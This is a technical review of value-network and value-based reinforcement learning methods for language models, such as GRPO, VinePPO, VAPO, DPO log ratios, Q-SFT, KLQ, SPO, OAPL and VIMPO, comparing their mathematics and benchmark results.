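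The weights vary so much that a few tokens dominate each update. With beta at 0.1, the toy example's advantages of +0.25, −0.05 and −0.45 give weights of 12, 0.6 and 0.01. On the picture game with the yes/no penalty, the trained policy's best score was −5.96, compared with −5.57 for guidance. The policy was also much harder to tune, with scores that had a standard deviation of 2.82 points across settings, compared with 0.46 for guidance. A second training method, GOLD, scored −7.58, about the same as fine-tuning on filtered dialogues.

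The best trained policy therefore kept most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, which had scored −10.85. But advantage-weighted regression trains on the original human text, not on the guided model's output. Training the policy on the guided model's own responses, or on its full set of probabilities at each token, would imitate it more closely. Liu and colleagues proposed a similar approach, training the policy to match the visit counts from their tree search. They expected this to be difficult because building the trees takes longer than collecting PPO rollouts, and a few dozen visits give only a weak signal across such a large vocabulary.

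## Doubts about value networks, 2024 to 2025

Starting in 2024, many developers stopped training value networks. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1, its widely copied reasoning model released in January 2025, without one. Developers had two reasons. One was that even exact per-token values would not improve training on text. The other was that exact values would help, but the value networks of the time were too inaccurate to be worth training. Some of the best-known evidence cited for the first reason supports only the second.

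### One action per response

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) treat the whole response as a single action, because the reward model scores only the finished response and adding a given token always has the same result. They also argue that PPO's value network solves a problem RLHF doesn't have. In most reinforcement learning, the policy starts out random, and its updates are so noisy that it needs predicted values to learn. A pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are steadier from the start.

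RLOO, a method from 2019, replaces the value network with a *leave-one-out* baseline, the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has a baseline of 0 and a weight of 1. The others each have a baseline of 1/3 and a weight of −1/3.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred each policy's text to the original response in the dataset. The policies started from Pythia and Llama models with about 7 billion parameters.

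| Method | Baseline | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | Other responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, 4 responses per prompt | None | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE | Running average of all rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient, lambda at 1 | Value network | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Value network | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

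PPO came last in all three columns. Its score of 32.0 probably came from a run that went wrong, since PPO's dialogue responses averaged about 17 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO.

Comparing the third and fourth rows is the closest test of whether values help. REINFORCE subtracts one running average from every reward, while the policy gradient method subtracts a value network's prediction at each token and did no better. A running average ignores the difficulty of the prompt, so a good value network should have been a better baseline. Either noise hardly mattered, as Ahmadian and colleagues argue, or the network's predictions were poor.

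Another of their experiments suggests that the value network predicted poorly. PPO earned steadily less reward in training as they lowered lambda from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. With exact values, a lambda of 0 would give every token its true advantage, free of noise from later tokens. The result shows that relying on this network did harm, but not that values are unnecessary.

### GRPO's group baseline

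*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which does not use a value network. The paper argued that a value network takes substantial memory and compute, and that it is difficult to make one accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward.

GRPO samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the advantage for every token in that response. For a group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

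| Response | Reward | Reward minus average | GRPO advantage | Leave-one-out weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

GRPO's average includes the response's own reward. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* that, before dividing by the standard deviation, this shrinks the expected update to (G − 1)/G of its true size for a group of G responses. With four responses, the expected update is three-quarters of its true size, which a higher learning rate can offset. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more because it gives extra weight to rare outcomes. If two responses in four are correct, each correct response gets an advantage of 1. In a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, a single correct response would get 7.9.

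Giving every token the same advantage discards information about which tokens mattered. In the earlier wallet problem, the model wrote that Betty needs $200, corrected itself and reached the right answer. GRPO reinforces the mistake in that response as strongly as the correction.

Over many responses, the mistake still becomes less likely, as it does under PPO with lambda at 1, because most responses that contain it fail. But GRPO needs more responses than it would with accurate per-token values, because it also raises or lowers the probability of every token that made no difference, and those changes cancel out only over many samples.

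GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the per-token rewards to the loss. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that PPO's penalties add up over a response and so may discourage long reasoning.

The same paper also argues that a partial response is a poor guide to the final reward, since a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. This objection to value networks is weaker than it first appears, because V is only a probability. A network that predicts 0.6 throughout the first thousand tokens may be correct if those tokens barely change the odds.

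DeepSeek's comparison suggests that PPO's poor results came largely from its lambda setting. On the MATH problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when lambda was 0.95, the usual default, but nearly matched it when lambda was 1. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because it needs less memory and less tuning, and used it for both R1 and R1-Zero, a version trained without worked examples. Most of the replications listed in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also used GRPO, though a few used PPO.

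### Checking predictions by restarting generation

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested value networks directly. They divided solutions to mathematics problems into reasoning steps. Because a language model can restart from any prefix, they could estimate the true value at each step from 256 continuations, with a standard error of at most about three percentage points.

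They first fine-tuned models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on worked solutions, then trained them with PPO on GSM8K and MATH. The value networks seemed to work well by the usual measure, *explained variance*, which is the share of the variation in values that the predictions account for. It was between 0.7 and 0.9.

The networks did far worse at comparing alternatives. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the researchers sampled five next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the network gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than guessing, which would be right one time in five. It also often gave high values to nearly hopeless prefixes and low values to promising ones. Its errors were larger later in the solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied.

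A value network can have high explained variance because it separates easy problems from hard ones, yet still rank candidate steps poorly. If true values across all prefixes have a standard deviation of 0.35 and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.15, the explained variance is 1 − 0.15²/0.35², or about 0.82. But if five candidate steps have true values between 0.58 and 0.65, independent errors of that size will nearly hide the differences between them.

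VinePPO drops the value network and estimates values by sampling during training. At each step of a response, the current policy writes nine continuations, and their average reward is the value estimate, V. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, the change in V over that step. The policy doesn't train on the continuations. Estimates from nine samples are noisy but have no systematic error, so mistakes average out across updates.

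On the five-step test, these estimates identified the best step with high accuracy throughout training, so the alternatives differed enough to be told apart. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO, RLOO and a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with both models and on both sets of problems. Its lead was larger on MATH, the harder set.

The next table compares the cost of VinePPO with that of PPO on MATH.

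| | 1.1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per update, PPO | 80 s | 312 s |
| Time per update, VinePPO | 380 s | 583 s |
| Reduction in updates to reach PPO's best accuracy | 9-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Reduction in total time to reach it | 3-fold | 1.5-fold |

VinePPO was also more accurate than PPO at the same KL divergence from the fine-tuned model that both started from. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute this to how the methods treat the many steps that don't affect the chance of success. VinePPO gives these steps an advantage of zero and doesn't adjust them, whereas the other methods keep adjusting them. VinePPO worked better with nine continuations per step than with three, and better with three than with one.

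VinePPO's result is the best evidence against the claim that values are useless for text, although the comparison with PPO changes two things at once. The PPO runs used a lambda of 1, the best setting the researchers found between 0.95 and 1, so PPO weighted each token by the final reward minus V. VinePPO uses more accurate values and also judges each step by its immediate effect. The second change depends on the first, since judging steps that way works only when the values are accurate.

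The comparison with GRPO did not control for computation. Every method trained on the same number of responses, but VinePPO also generated many extra continuations. GRPO might have closed some of the gap if it had used the same amount of computation to sample larger groups.

Those continuations also limit where VinePPO is practical. For a response with ten equal steps, generating nine continuations from the start of each step takes roughly 50 times as many tokens as the response itself. With 100 steps, it takes about 450 times as many. The experiments capped responses at 1,024 tokens, while reasoning models often write many thousands.

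### Why long responses broke PPO

Researchers at ByteDance tried to repair the value network instead. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. With standard PPO, the model's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The researchers traced the failure to two common practices carried over from RLHF.

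The first was starting the value network as a copy of a reward model. A reward model tends to give lower scores to less complete responses. Used as a value network, it predicts values that start low and rise as the response grows, so each token seems to improve the expected outcome even when it doesn't. An early token's advantage includes more of these false gains than a late token's. Training therefore favoured early tokens over later ones, and the model learned to stop sooner.

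The second habit was using a lambda of 0.95 for the value network's training targets. In long responses, this gives the final reward almost no weight in the targets for early tokens, as it does in their advantages. Those targets come almost entirely from the network's predictions for later tokens, so a network that starts out wrong learns mostly from its own errors.

Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, changes both habits:

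- **Value pretraining.** Before the policy starts to change, it writes responses while the value network learns to predict their final rewards. The network's loss first drops quickly as its predictions reach the right range, then falls slowly as it learns which tokens help.
- **Separate lambdas.** The value network uses a lambda of 1, so every prefix has the observed reward as its target. The policy keeps a lambda of 0.95, which makes its updates less noisy.

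The main test was AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Scores are the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, under two limits on text length.

| Method | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | – |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 38.9 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.8 |

The advantage over GRPO did not extend to other subjects. At the longer limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on graduate-level science questions and 12.8% on programming problems, compared with 49.4% and 12.6% for GRPO. The AIME result is the fairest comparison because most of the training data was mathematical, but it is only one test.

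Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's lambda while keeping the value network's at 1. AIME accuracy was 34.3% with the policy's lambda at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Ahmadian and colleagues, in contrast, had found that 1 worked best. The two studies differed in their tasks and in the quality of their value networks, and a better network makes it safer to rely on predicted values.

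### VAPO's lead over methods without values

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both repairs and made the policy's lambda depend on the length of the response:

lambda = 1 − 1/(0.05 × length)

This gives a lambda of 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The effective horizon of each token's advantage is then about 5% of the response, compared with about 20 tokens for a fixed lambda of 0.95. At either length, the final reward still has a direct weight of only about two in a billion in the first token's advantage. The policy gradient for early tokens therefore depends almost entirely on the value network.

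VAPO makes four other changes, including a higher upper clipping limit and an extra next-token loss on correct responses. The table gives AIME 2024 scores for the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. DAPO refines GRPO.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
| DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
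| VAPO without separate lambdas | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent lambda | 45 |
| VAPO without the loss on correct responses | 54 |

Three repeated runs all peaked at 60 or 61. Removing any of the three value-related changes made VAPO score lower than DAPO, so a value network trained in the old way was worse than none. VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO, about three problems on a 30-problem exam, overstates what the values contributed, because the lead was only four points without the loss on correct responses, which needs no values. The comparison with DeepSeek's model is even less exact, because DeepSeek did not release its training data.

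*VAPO* also mentions Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 2025 system that used a value network with lambda set to 1 and did about as well as GRPO and DAPO. DeepSeek's PPO runs had given similar results. A value network used only as a baseline seems to improve little on a group average. The larger gains came when training also used values to judge individual tokens or steps.

The two ByteDance papers evaluate their value networks mainly by benchmark scores and don't repeat Kazemnejad and colleagues' test of ranking alternative steps. Better scores don't establish that the networks' per-token predictions had become accurate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *TPPO* that a standard PPO value network still correctly predicted only about half the time whether the chance of success would rise or fall between two points in a response.

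## Training the model's own probabilities to encode values, 2024 to 2026

Guidance starts from known values and calculates new token probabilities. Since 2024, several groups have used the same formula in reverse, reading values from the probabilities of a model in training. At the penalised optimum,

Q = β ln(policy / base) + V

where "policy" and "base" stand for the two models' probabilities for the token. The scaled log ratio, β ln(policy / base), is therefore the token's penalised advantage. In the toy example with beta at 0.5, it is +0.21 for "expand", −0.09 for "factor" and −0.49 for "guess". Adding the penalised V of 0.59 gives back the Q-values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1.

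Every policy has log ratios, but they equal the true advantages only at the optimum. A policy still identical to the base model has log ratios of zero, which amounts to rating every token as equally good. Training has to bring these implied values into line with the rewards. Since Q after one token equals V before the next, the V terms cancel over a whole response, except for the one at the prompt:

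β × total log ratio = reward − V(prompt)

In the three-token example with beta at 0.2, V at the prompt is 0.78. A successful response should therefore become 2.9 times as likely as under the base model, and a failed one about a fiftieth as likely. A policy that satisfies this equation for every possible response is the penalised optimum. Most methods in this section train the model towards some version of this equation. They differ in where they get V, which model they use as the base, and whose responses they train on.

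### What DPO's log ratios contain

DPO uses the equation on preference pairs. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so V cancels and the loss is

loss = −ln σ(β × (log ratio of the preferred response − log ratio of the rejected one))

Suppose beta is 0.1, the preferred response's log-probability is 2 nats higher than under the base model, and the rejected response's is 3 lower. Their implied rewards differ by 0.5, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 62%.

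The original DPO derivation of this loss treated each response as a single action. Rafailov and colleagues derived it again token by token. In their derivation, a token's scaled log ratio equals any reward at that token, plus V after the token, minus V before it. The log ratios spread the final reward over the tokens without changing which policy is best or which response people should prefer. Rafailov and colleagues proved that log ratios can represent in this way any reward that fits the standard preference formula.

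Rafailov and colleagues support their theory much better than they support the claim that real models learn useful token values. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summarisation data. They then changed two facts in a correct summary of a post about a job offer, raising the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and turning the entry-level job into a management one. The log ratios stood out at the two errors and changed little elsewhere. The result is promising, but it comes from a handful of examples with conspicuous errors, and they describe it as qualitative. They did not compare the log ratios with success rates measured by sampling continuations.

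Ordinary training also differs from the setting of the theorem. DPO's loss depends only on the sum of the token log ratios in each response, so moving one nat from one token's log ratio to another's in the same response doesn't change the loss. Comparisons between many overlapping responses would determine how to divide the total among tokens, but a preference dataset usually has only one pair per prompt, so the division depends on how the network generalises.

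A second experiment used beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps those with the highest total probability. If the policy is optimal, this amounts to searching for responses that have a high reward and are still likely under the base model. With five beams, the summaries' win rate against the human-preferred ones rose by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 test prompts. Mudgal and colleagues got a similar gain from guidance with a separate value network. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and won less often, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the implied reward.

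The token-level view also explains why DPO often makes the preferred responses less likely. Averaged over text from the base model, the log ratio equals minus the KL divergence of the base model from the policy, so it is negative whenever the two differ. In the toy example it averages −0.08 nats. Developers often fine-tune the base model on the preferred responses before running DPO, so those responses are typical base-model text and their average probability falls too. The lost probability moves to other responses, which may not be in the dataset.

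Some systems also use log ratios to guide another model, adding the log ratio between a small model's tuned and untuned versions to a larger model's log probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues point out that this guides the larger model with penalised advantages, using the pair of small models instead of a value network.

### Q-SFT: cross-entropy weighted by value

Q-SFT stores values in the probabilities themselves, without using log ratios. It trains on a fixed collection of games or dialogues, with rewards scaled so that no total exceeds 1. A value can then double as a probability. For a token from the data with a value target w, the loss is

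loss = −w ln p(token) − Σ ((1 − w)/(N − 1)) ln p(other)

where N is the size of the vocabulary and the sum covers all the other tokens. With w at 1, this is ordinary next-token training. With w at 0.2, the loss puts a weight of 0.2 on the token and spreads the remaining 0.8 evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

Common tokens get more training than rare ones, so p settles near the token's frequency in the data multiplied by its value. If "factor", "expand" and "guess" appeared 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, their learned probabilities would be about 0.30, 0.24 and 0.01. Dividing by the frequencies recovers the Q-values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Q-SFT gets the frequencies from a second copy of the model, fine-tuned normally on the same data. It sets w by bootstrapping, adding any immediate reward to the highest value of p/frequency among the next tokens.

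*Q-SFT* proves that p never exceeds the true Q and never falls below Q times the token's frequency, except for tokens with negligible values. The estimate is therefore conservative, but the bounds can be far apart, as they are for "expand" (0.24 and 0.8).

The weighted loss makes the trained copy unsuitable for generating text. In the toy example, its three learned probabilities sum to 0.55, and the other 0.45 goes to tokens that never appear in the data. Sampling from this copy would therefore produce an arbitrary token almost half the time. Q-SFT instead takes the likelihoods from the ordinary fine-tuned copy and multiplies each one by exp(p/β) during generation, where p is the weighted copy's probability for the same token. This avoids adding a new output head but requires running two models to generate a response.

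That formula uses p without dividing by the frequency. In the toy example, it gives "factor" a bigger boost than "expand", because p is 0.30 for "factor" and 0.24 for "expand". With beta at 0.5, the new probabilities would be 0.65, 0.29 and 0.06, and the chance of success would rise from 0.55 to only 0.56, compared with 0.62 using the recovered Q-values. The flaw matters most when the best token is rare in the data.

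Even so, Q-SFT performed well in the paper's tests. The table shows average returns over 100 games for models with the GPT-2 medium architecture (345 million parameters). Higher is better.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty questions | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |

On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Q-SFT scored 0.63, compared with 0.55 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.60 for GPT-3.5, the much larger model that had generated the training data. In a simulated household, a vision-language model trained with Q-SFT completed 19% of cleaning tasks and 18% of cooling tasks, while one trained with ordinary fine-tuning completed no tasks of either kind.

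Q-SFT clearly outperformed ILQL on the game Twenty Questions when both used larger versions of GPT-2 and a tenth of the data. This result is the best support for the paper's argument about preserving pretrained knowledge. But the chess and Wordle models started from random weights, so pretraining can't explain their results. The experiments included neither PPO nor fine-tuning on filtered samples. They show that a model can learn useful values from mediocre data with a supervised-style loss, but they don't show how this approach compares with RLHF.

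### KLQ and its test against PPO

*KL-regularised Q-learning* (KLQ) most closely resembles PPO-based RLHF. It uses the same kind of reward model, fresh rollouts and KL penalty, but replaces PPO's clipped policy update with a regression onto values. Brown and colleagues define each token's Q-value as the scaled log ratio of its probabilities under the trained and reference models, plus the state value V.

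KLQ still learns a value function, V, using a randomly initialised output head on the policy network. The policy starts as a copy of the base model, so the log ratios are initially zero and every token after a given prefix has the same Q. Starting from a pretrained policy is easy in PPO but hard in most Q-learning methods, and KLQ's definition of Q solves this problem.

The training loss is the squared difference between Q and a target, G, calculated as follows:

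δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Qₜ

Gₜ = Qₜ + δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

G is a lambda-return. As in PPO, lambda controls how much the target depends on the network's later predictions. The reward is only the reward model's score, with no separate KL penalty, because Q already contains the log ratio. Writing out δ gives rₜ − β ln(policy / base) + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ, which is PPO's one-step error with the KL penalty subtracted. For the same network and rollout, the initial gap between G and Q therefore equals PPO's advantage.

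In the earlier four-token example with lambda at 0.95, the second token had an advantage of 0.26. PPO uses 0.26 to weight the policy update and trains V with a separate loss. KLQ has a single loss, which sets a target for Q 0.26 above its current value. Raising either V or the token's log probability raises Q. The first gradient step pushes V up in proportion to the gap and the log probability up in proportion to beta times the gap.

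V is the same for every token after a prefix, so it can't represent differences between those tokens. The log ratios can represent those differences, but not an improvement shared by all the tokens, because probabilities must sum to one. If the loss reached its minimum on exact targets, V would be the penalised value and the policy would be the penalised optimum for those targets.

### Why KLQ's updates match a form of PPO

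Brown and colleagues prove that KLQ's updates match those of a modified PPO. Their proof allows for cautious updates that move Q only a fraction α of the way to its target. Let T be the average lambda-return after a given token. The main steps are:

1. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average target, so the new Q is (1 − α) × old Q + α × T.
2. The new policy is proportional to base × exp(new Q / β).
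3. The old policy was proportional to base × exp(old Q / β). Substituting this makes the new policy proportional to (old policy)^(1 − α) × (base × exp(T/β))^α.
4. That distribution maximises the expected T minus two penalties. One is β times the KL divergence from the base model, and the other is β(1 − α)/α times the KL divergence from the old policy.

A less common version of PPO replaces clipping with a KL penalty for moving away from the old policy. The objective in step 4 is the same except that it measures the KL divergence in the other direction. The penalty for moving away from the old policy is as strong as the one for moving away from the base model when α is 0.5, and nine times as strong when α is 0.1.

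The experiments set α to 1, which removes the penalty for moving away from the old policy. The matching form of PPO therefore lacks the explicit limit on update size that makes PPO "proximal". In practice, KLQ's updates stay small because training takes only a few gradient steps on each batch.

The theorem also assumes that every update finds the exact minimum, with data covering every prefix and token. Neither method meets these conditions in practice, and most RLHF uses clipping, so the theorem doesn't imply that KLQ and ordinary PPO will produce the same model. It does show that regressing onto values can implement the same kind of penalised policy improvement, even though the losses look unrelated.

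### KLQ's results

Brown and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on TL;DR, a Reddit summarisation task, and on Anthropic-HH, a dialogue dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. Each run used 75,000 rollouts and took about five hours on four A100 GPUs. KLQ and PPO both used a beta of 0.05 and a lambda of 0.95. These values and KLQ's other settings came from a PPO implementation whose developers had tuned them for PPO.

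The methods reached similar rewards, though KLQ sometimes lagged slightly on dialogue. Their trade-offs between reward and KL divergence were also similar across values of beta, with differences that looked mostly like noise. Training took 5 hours 16 minutes with each method for summarisation, and the times for dialogue were within two minutes of each other.

The judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred KLQ's responses at every beta tested on both datasets, with the largest margin at high betas on summarisation. But each comparison used only 32 prompts, with each pair of responses judged once in each order. A win rate near 50% on 32 prompts has a standard error of about nine percentage points, and judging the same pair twice doesn't double the evidence. The researchers used the same 32 prompts at every beta, so an unusual set of prompts could have favoured KLQ throughout.

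Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ generalises better because it handles the KL penalty in a more principled way. This explanation would be more convincing if the two methods had also differed in reward or divergence. More prompts and repeated training runs could test it with fairly modest resources. On present evidence, replacing PPO's policy update with value regression made little measurable difference when the reward, base model and penalty stayed the same.

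Brown and colleagues also found that KLQ worked about as well with a lambda of 0.95 as with any other value, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues had found that PPO did best with a lambda of 1. KLQ samples only one response per prompt, so it has no group average as a baseline and may gain more from predicted values.

### Removing the value head

*Soft Policy Optimization* (SPO) keeps the log ratios but drops KLQ's value head. Cohen and colleagues estimate V at the prompt once, before training, using 800 base-model responses. The Q of any later token is that estimate plus the sum of the scaled log ratios up to that token.

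Values built this way are consistent with each other at every step, however bad the policy is. The base model's average of policy/base over the next token is the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is always 1, so the penalised average of the next Q-values always equals the current one. Ordinary Q-learning has to learn this consistency, whereas SPO only has to make the final Q-value equal the reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that if it does so for every response, all the earlier Q-values are right too.

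They give a correct program a reward of 0 and a wrong one −1, and set beta to 1/ln(100,000), or about 0.087. The optimal model's odds of giving a wrong response rather than a right one are then 100,000 times lower than the base model's. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, V is −0.40, and training should make each right response about 100 times as likely as before and each wrong one about a thousandth as likely.

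These targets don't depend on which model wrote the response. SPO can therefore learn from old rollouts and from responses written by other models or people, whereas PPO works best on text from the current policy. Cohen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on programming-contest problems, using either SPO's own rollouts alone or an equal mix of those rollouts and stored correct solutions. The stored solutions included some written by people, by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and in earlier PPO and SPO runs.

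PPO, with the same beta, solved 8.4% of test problems in one attempt, compared with 6.3% for SPO with the mixed data and 6.0% for SPO with its own rollouts. With ten attempts per problem, SPO's success rate kept rising through training and finished above PPO's, which fell slightly because PPO had settled on one solution per problem. SPO would therefore be more useful to someone who can run tests on ten candidates.

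SPO also ran about 85% faster because it updated the weights on the text-generating machines every ten batches, while PPO updated them every batch. Using stored solutions for half the data also halved the amount of sampling needed.

*Trajectory Bellman residual minimisation*, another method from 2025, avoids the 800 samples per prompt by reading V from the model. A language model produces a raw score for each token, and a softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding the same number to all the raw scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. The overall level of the scores can therefore store V without affecting what the model writes. The method trains on the squared gap between the two sides of the equation for the whole response, and needs only one response per prompt.

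Errors in V make these updates noisy. If V at the prompt is too high by 0.3, the gap is wrong by 0.3 for every response to that prompt. With several responses per prompt, one can subtract the average gap of the others from each response's gap, as RLOO does with rewards. The shared error then cancels, but so does V, so the loss only compares the responses with each other. For the raw scores to keep storing V, the loss must keep some weight on the original gap.

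### Training on old samples

Large training systems often generate text on one set of machines and update the policy on another. The samples then come from an older policy, and even identical weights can give slightly different probabilities on the two sets of machines. PPO and GRPO usually correct for this with probability ratios, which become noisy when the policies differ a lot.

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) instead use a value-style regression called OAPL in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*. OAPL replaces the base model in the equation with the older policy that wrote the samples. It estimates V from a group of that policy's responses, using the same shortcut formula as Q♯, and trains the model to minimize the squared difference between (β × total log ratio) and (reward − V). After a set number of updates, OAPL discards the old data and uses the current policy as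 both the new sampler and the new reference.

Ritter and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with OAPL and GRPO, and tested the results on three mathematics competitions. OAPL's sampling policy was updated every 50 steps, while GRPO's samples were at most one step old. OAPL still scored higher on all three competitions, whether the models had one, five or ten attempts. The scores were averages of the best results from three runs. OAPL's outputs stayed varied during training, while GRPO's became much less so. OAPL training also remained stable when the sampling policy was up to 100 steps old.

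Ritter and colleagues also compared OAPL on programming with DeepCoder, a public model trained with a refined version of GRPO. Starting from the same 14-billion-parameter model, OAPL matched or slightly beat DeepCoder on 279 problems. It used about 200,000 training samples, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000, or about 580,000 if DeepCoder's shorter early samples are counted as half. At one stage, OAPL went about 400 updates without refreshing its samples. The comparison slightly favours OAPL because they chose the best of four checkpoints using the test results.

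OAPL doesn't keep the policy near the original base model. Two exact rounds would multiply a response's original probability by exp(2 × reward / β), up to a constant, which is equivalent to one round with half the β. Each further round weakens the effective penalty again. The GRPO runs had no penalty for leaving the base model either, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how OAPL compares with KL-penalised RLHF.

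In practice, OAPL also departs from its theory by using two betas. For mathematics, Ritter and colleagues tried values of 1 and 5 when estimating V, but 0.01 and 0.001 in the loss. If one response in four is correct, V is 0.99 with beta at 0.01, but only 0.36 with beta at 1. Using 0.36 in a loss with beta at 0.01 gives each correct response a target log ratio of 64 nats. The average log ratio of the correct responses can't rise above about 1.4 nats, so no policy can meet these targets. OAPL therefore probably behaves more like a policy gradient with a group baseline and a pull towards the sampling policy than like a regression onto exact values.

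### VIMPO: ordinary values from log ratios

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, compare a related method with GRPO. VIMPO reads ordinary advantages from the policy by subtracting the KL divergence at each token:

advantage = β ln(policy / base) − β × KL

In the toy example, subtracting beta times the KL divergence (0.03) from the scaled log ratio of "expand" (0.21) gives 0.18. This equals the Q of "expand" (0.8) minus the new policy's average Q (0.62).

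VIMPO's loss has two parts. The first is the squared difference between the sum of these advantages and the response's baseline-adjusted reward, which is its reward minus its group's average. The second is a PPO-style clipped update that uses the same advantages token by token. This update doesn't use the reward directly. It raises the probability of tokens that the policy has already raised by more than the average, so it speeds up the changes the first part has begun, including any mistaken ones.

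Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with eight responses per prompt. In a second pair of runs, lasting 200 steps, they reversed each reward with a probability of 25%. The scores are accuracy percentages.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6 | 19.3 | 17.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| VIMPO | 81.6 | 21.7 | 20.8 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
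| GRPO, noisy rewards | 75.2 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 28.9 | 32.2 |
| VIMPO, noisy rewards | 78.2 | 18.3 | 14.9 | 32.3 | 35.9 |

VIMPO led on every test, but each result comes from a single training run. The largest gap without noise, on AIME 2025, was about one problem out of 30. Kang and colleagues tuned VIMPO's two extra settings but did not tune GRPO separately. They also did not test PPO or VAPO, so the results don't show whether implied values can match a good value network.

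VIMPO's lead over GRPO is larger when rewards are noisy, plausibly because a reversed reward in GRPO changes the weight of every token in the response, whereas VIMPO's clipped update depends on log ratios built up over many batches. Without the clipped update, VIMPO learned more slowly but stayed much closer to the base model. VIMPO needs the full token distributions of both models to calculate the KL divergence exactly, which could require a lot of computation for larger models or longer responses.

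### Different targets or different routes

The terms "value-based" and "policy-based" suggest that the methods aim at different things, but the mathematics mostly points the other way. For the squared loss on a whole response, the update to the response's log probability is proportional to

reward − V(prompt) − β × total log ratio

REINFORCE with a KL penalty uses the same weight, with V as the baseline. The two methods therefore update the policy in the same direction on average when trained on fresh samples from the current policy. Brown and colleagues trace a token-level version of this result to work from 2017. With the same base model and beta, PPO, KLQ, SPO and trajectory Bellman residual minimisation are all designed to reach the same KL-penalised optimum.

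Regression and policy gradients behave differently when the samples are old. The squared loss used in regression has the same ideal solution whatever the source of the responses, provided they cover enough possibilities. A policy gradient has to correct for the change in policy since the samples were generated, or it optimises a different objective. Regression is therefore a practical choice for a developer with a large store of good solutions or slow links between machines. With fresh rollouts and a modest number of updates, there is less reason to expect a difference, and KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards and divergences under those conditions.

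Two methods with the same target can still produce different imperfect policies, depending on where their samples come from and the shape of their loss. In the programming experiment, SPO and PPO used the same beta, but one did better with ten attempts and the other with a single attempt.

Some value-based methods have a different target because of how they define the value or the base. OAPL's target changes whenever it updates the sampling policy. Q-SFT learns values without subtracting future KL penalties. VIMPO also leaves those penalties out of its values, which changes the best choice of token.

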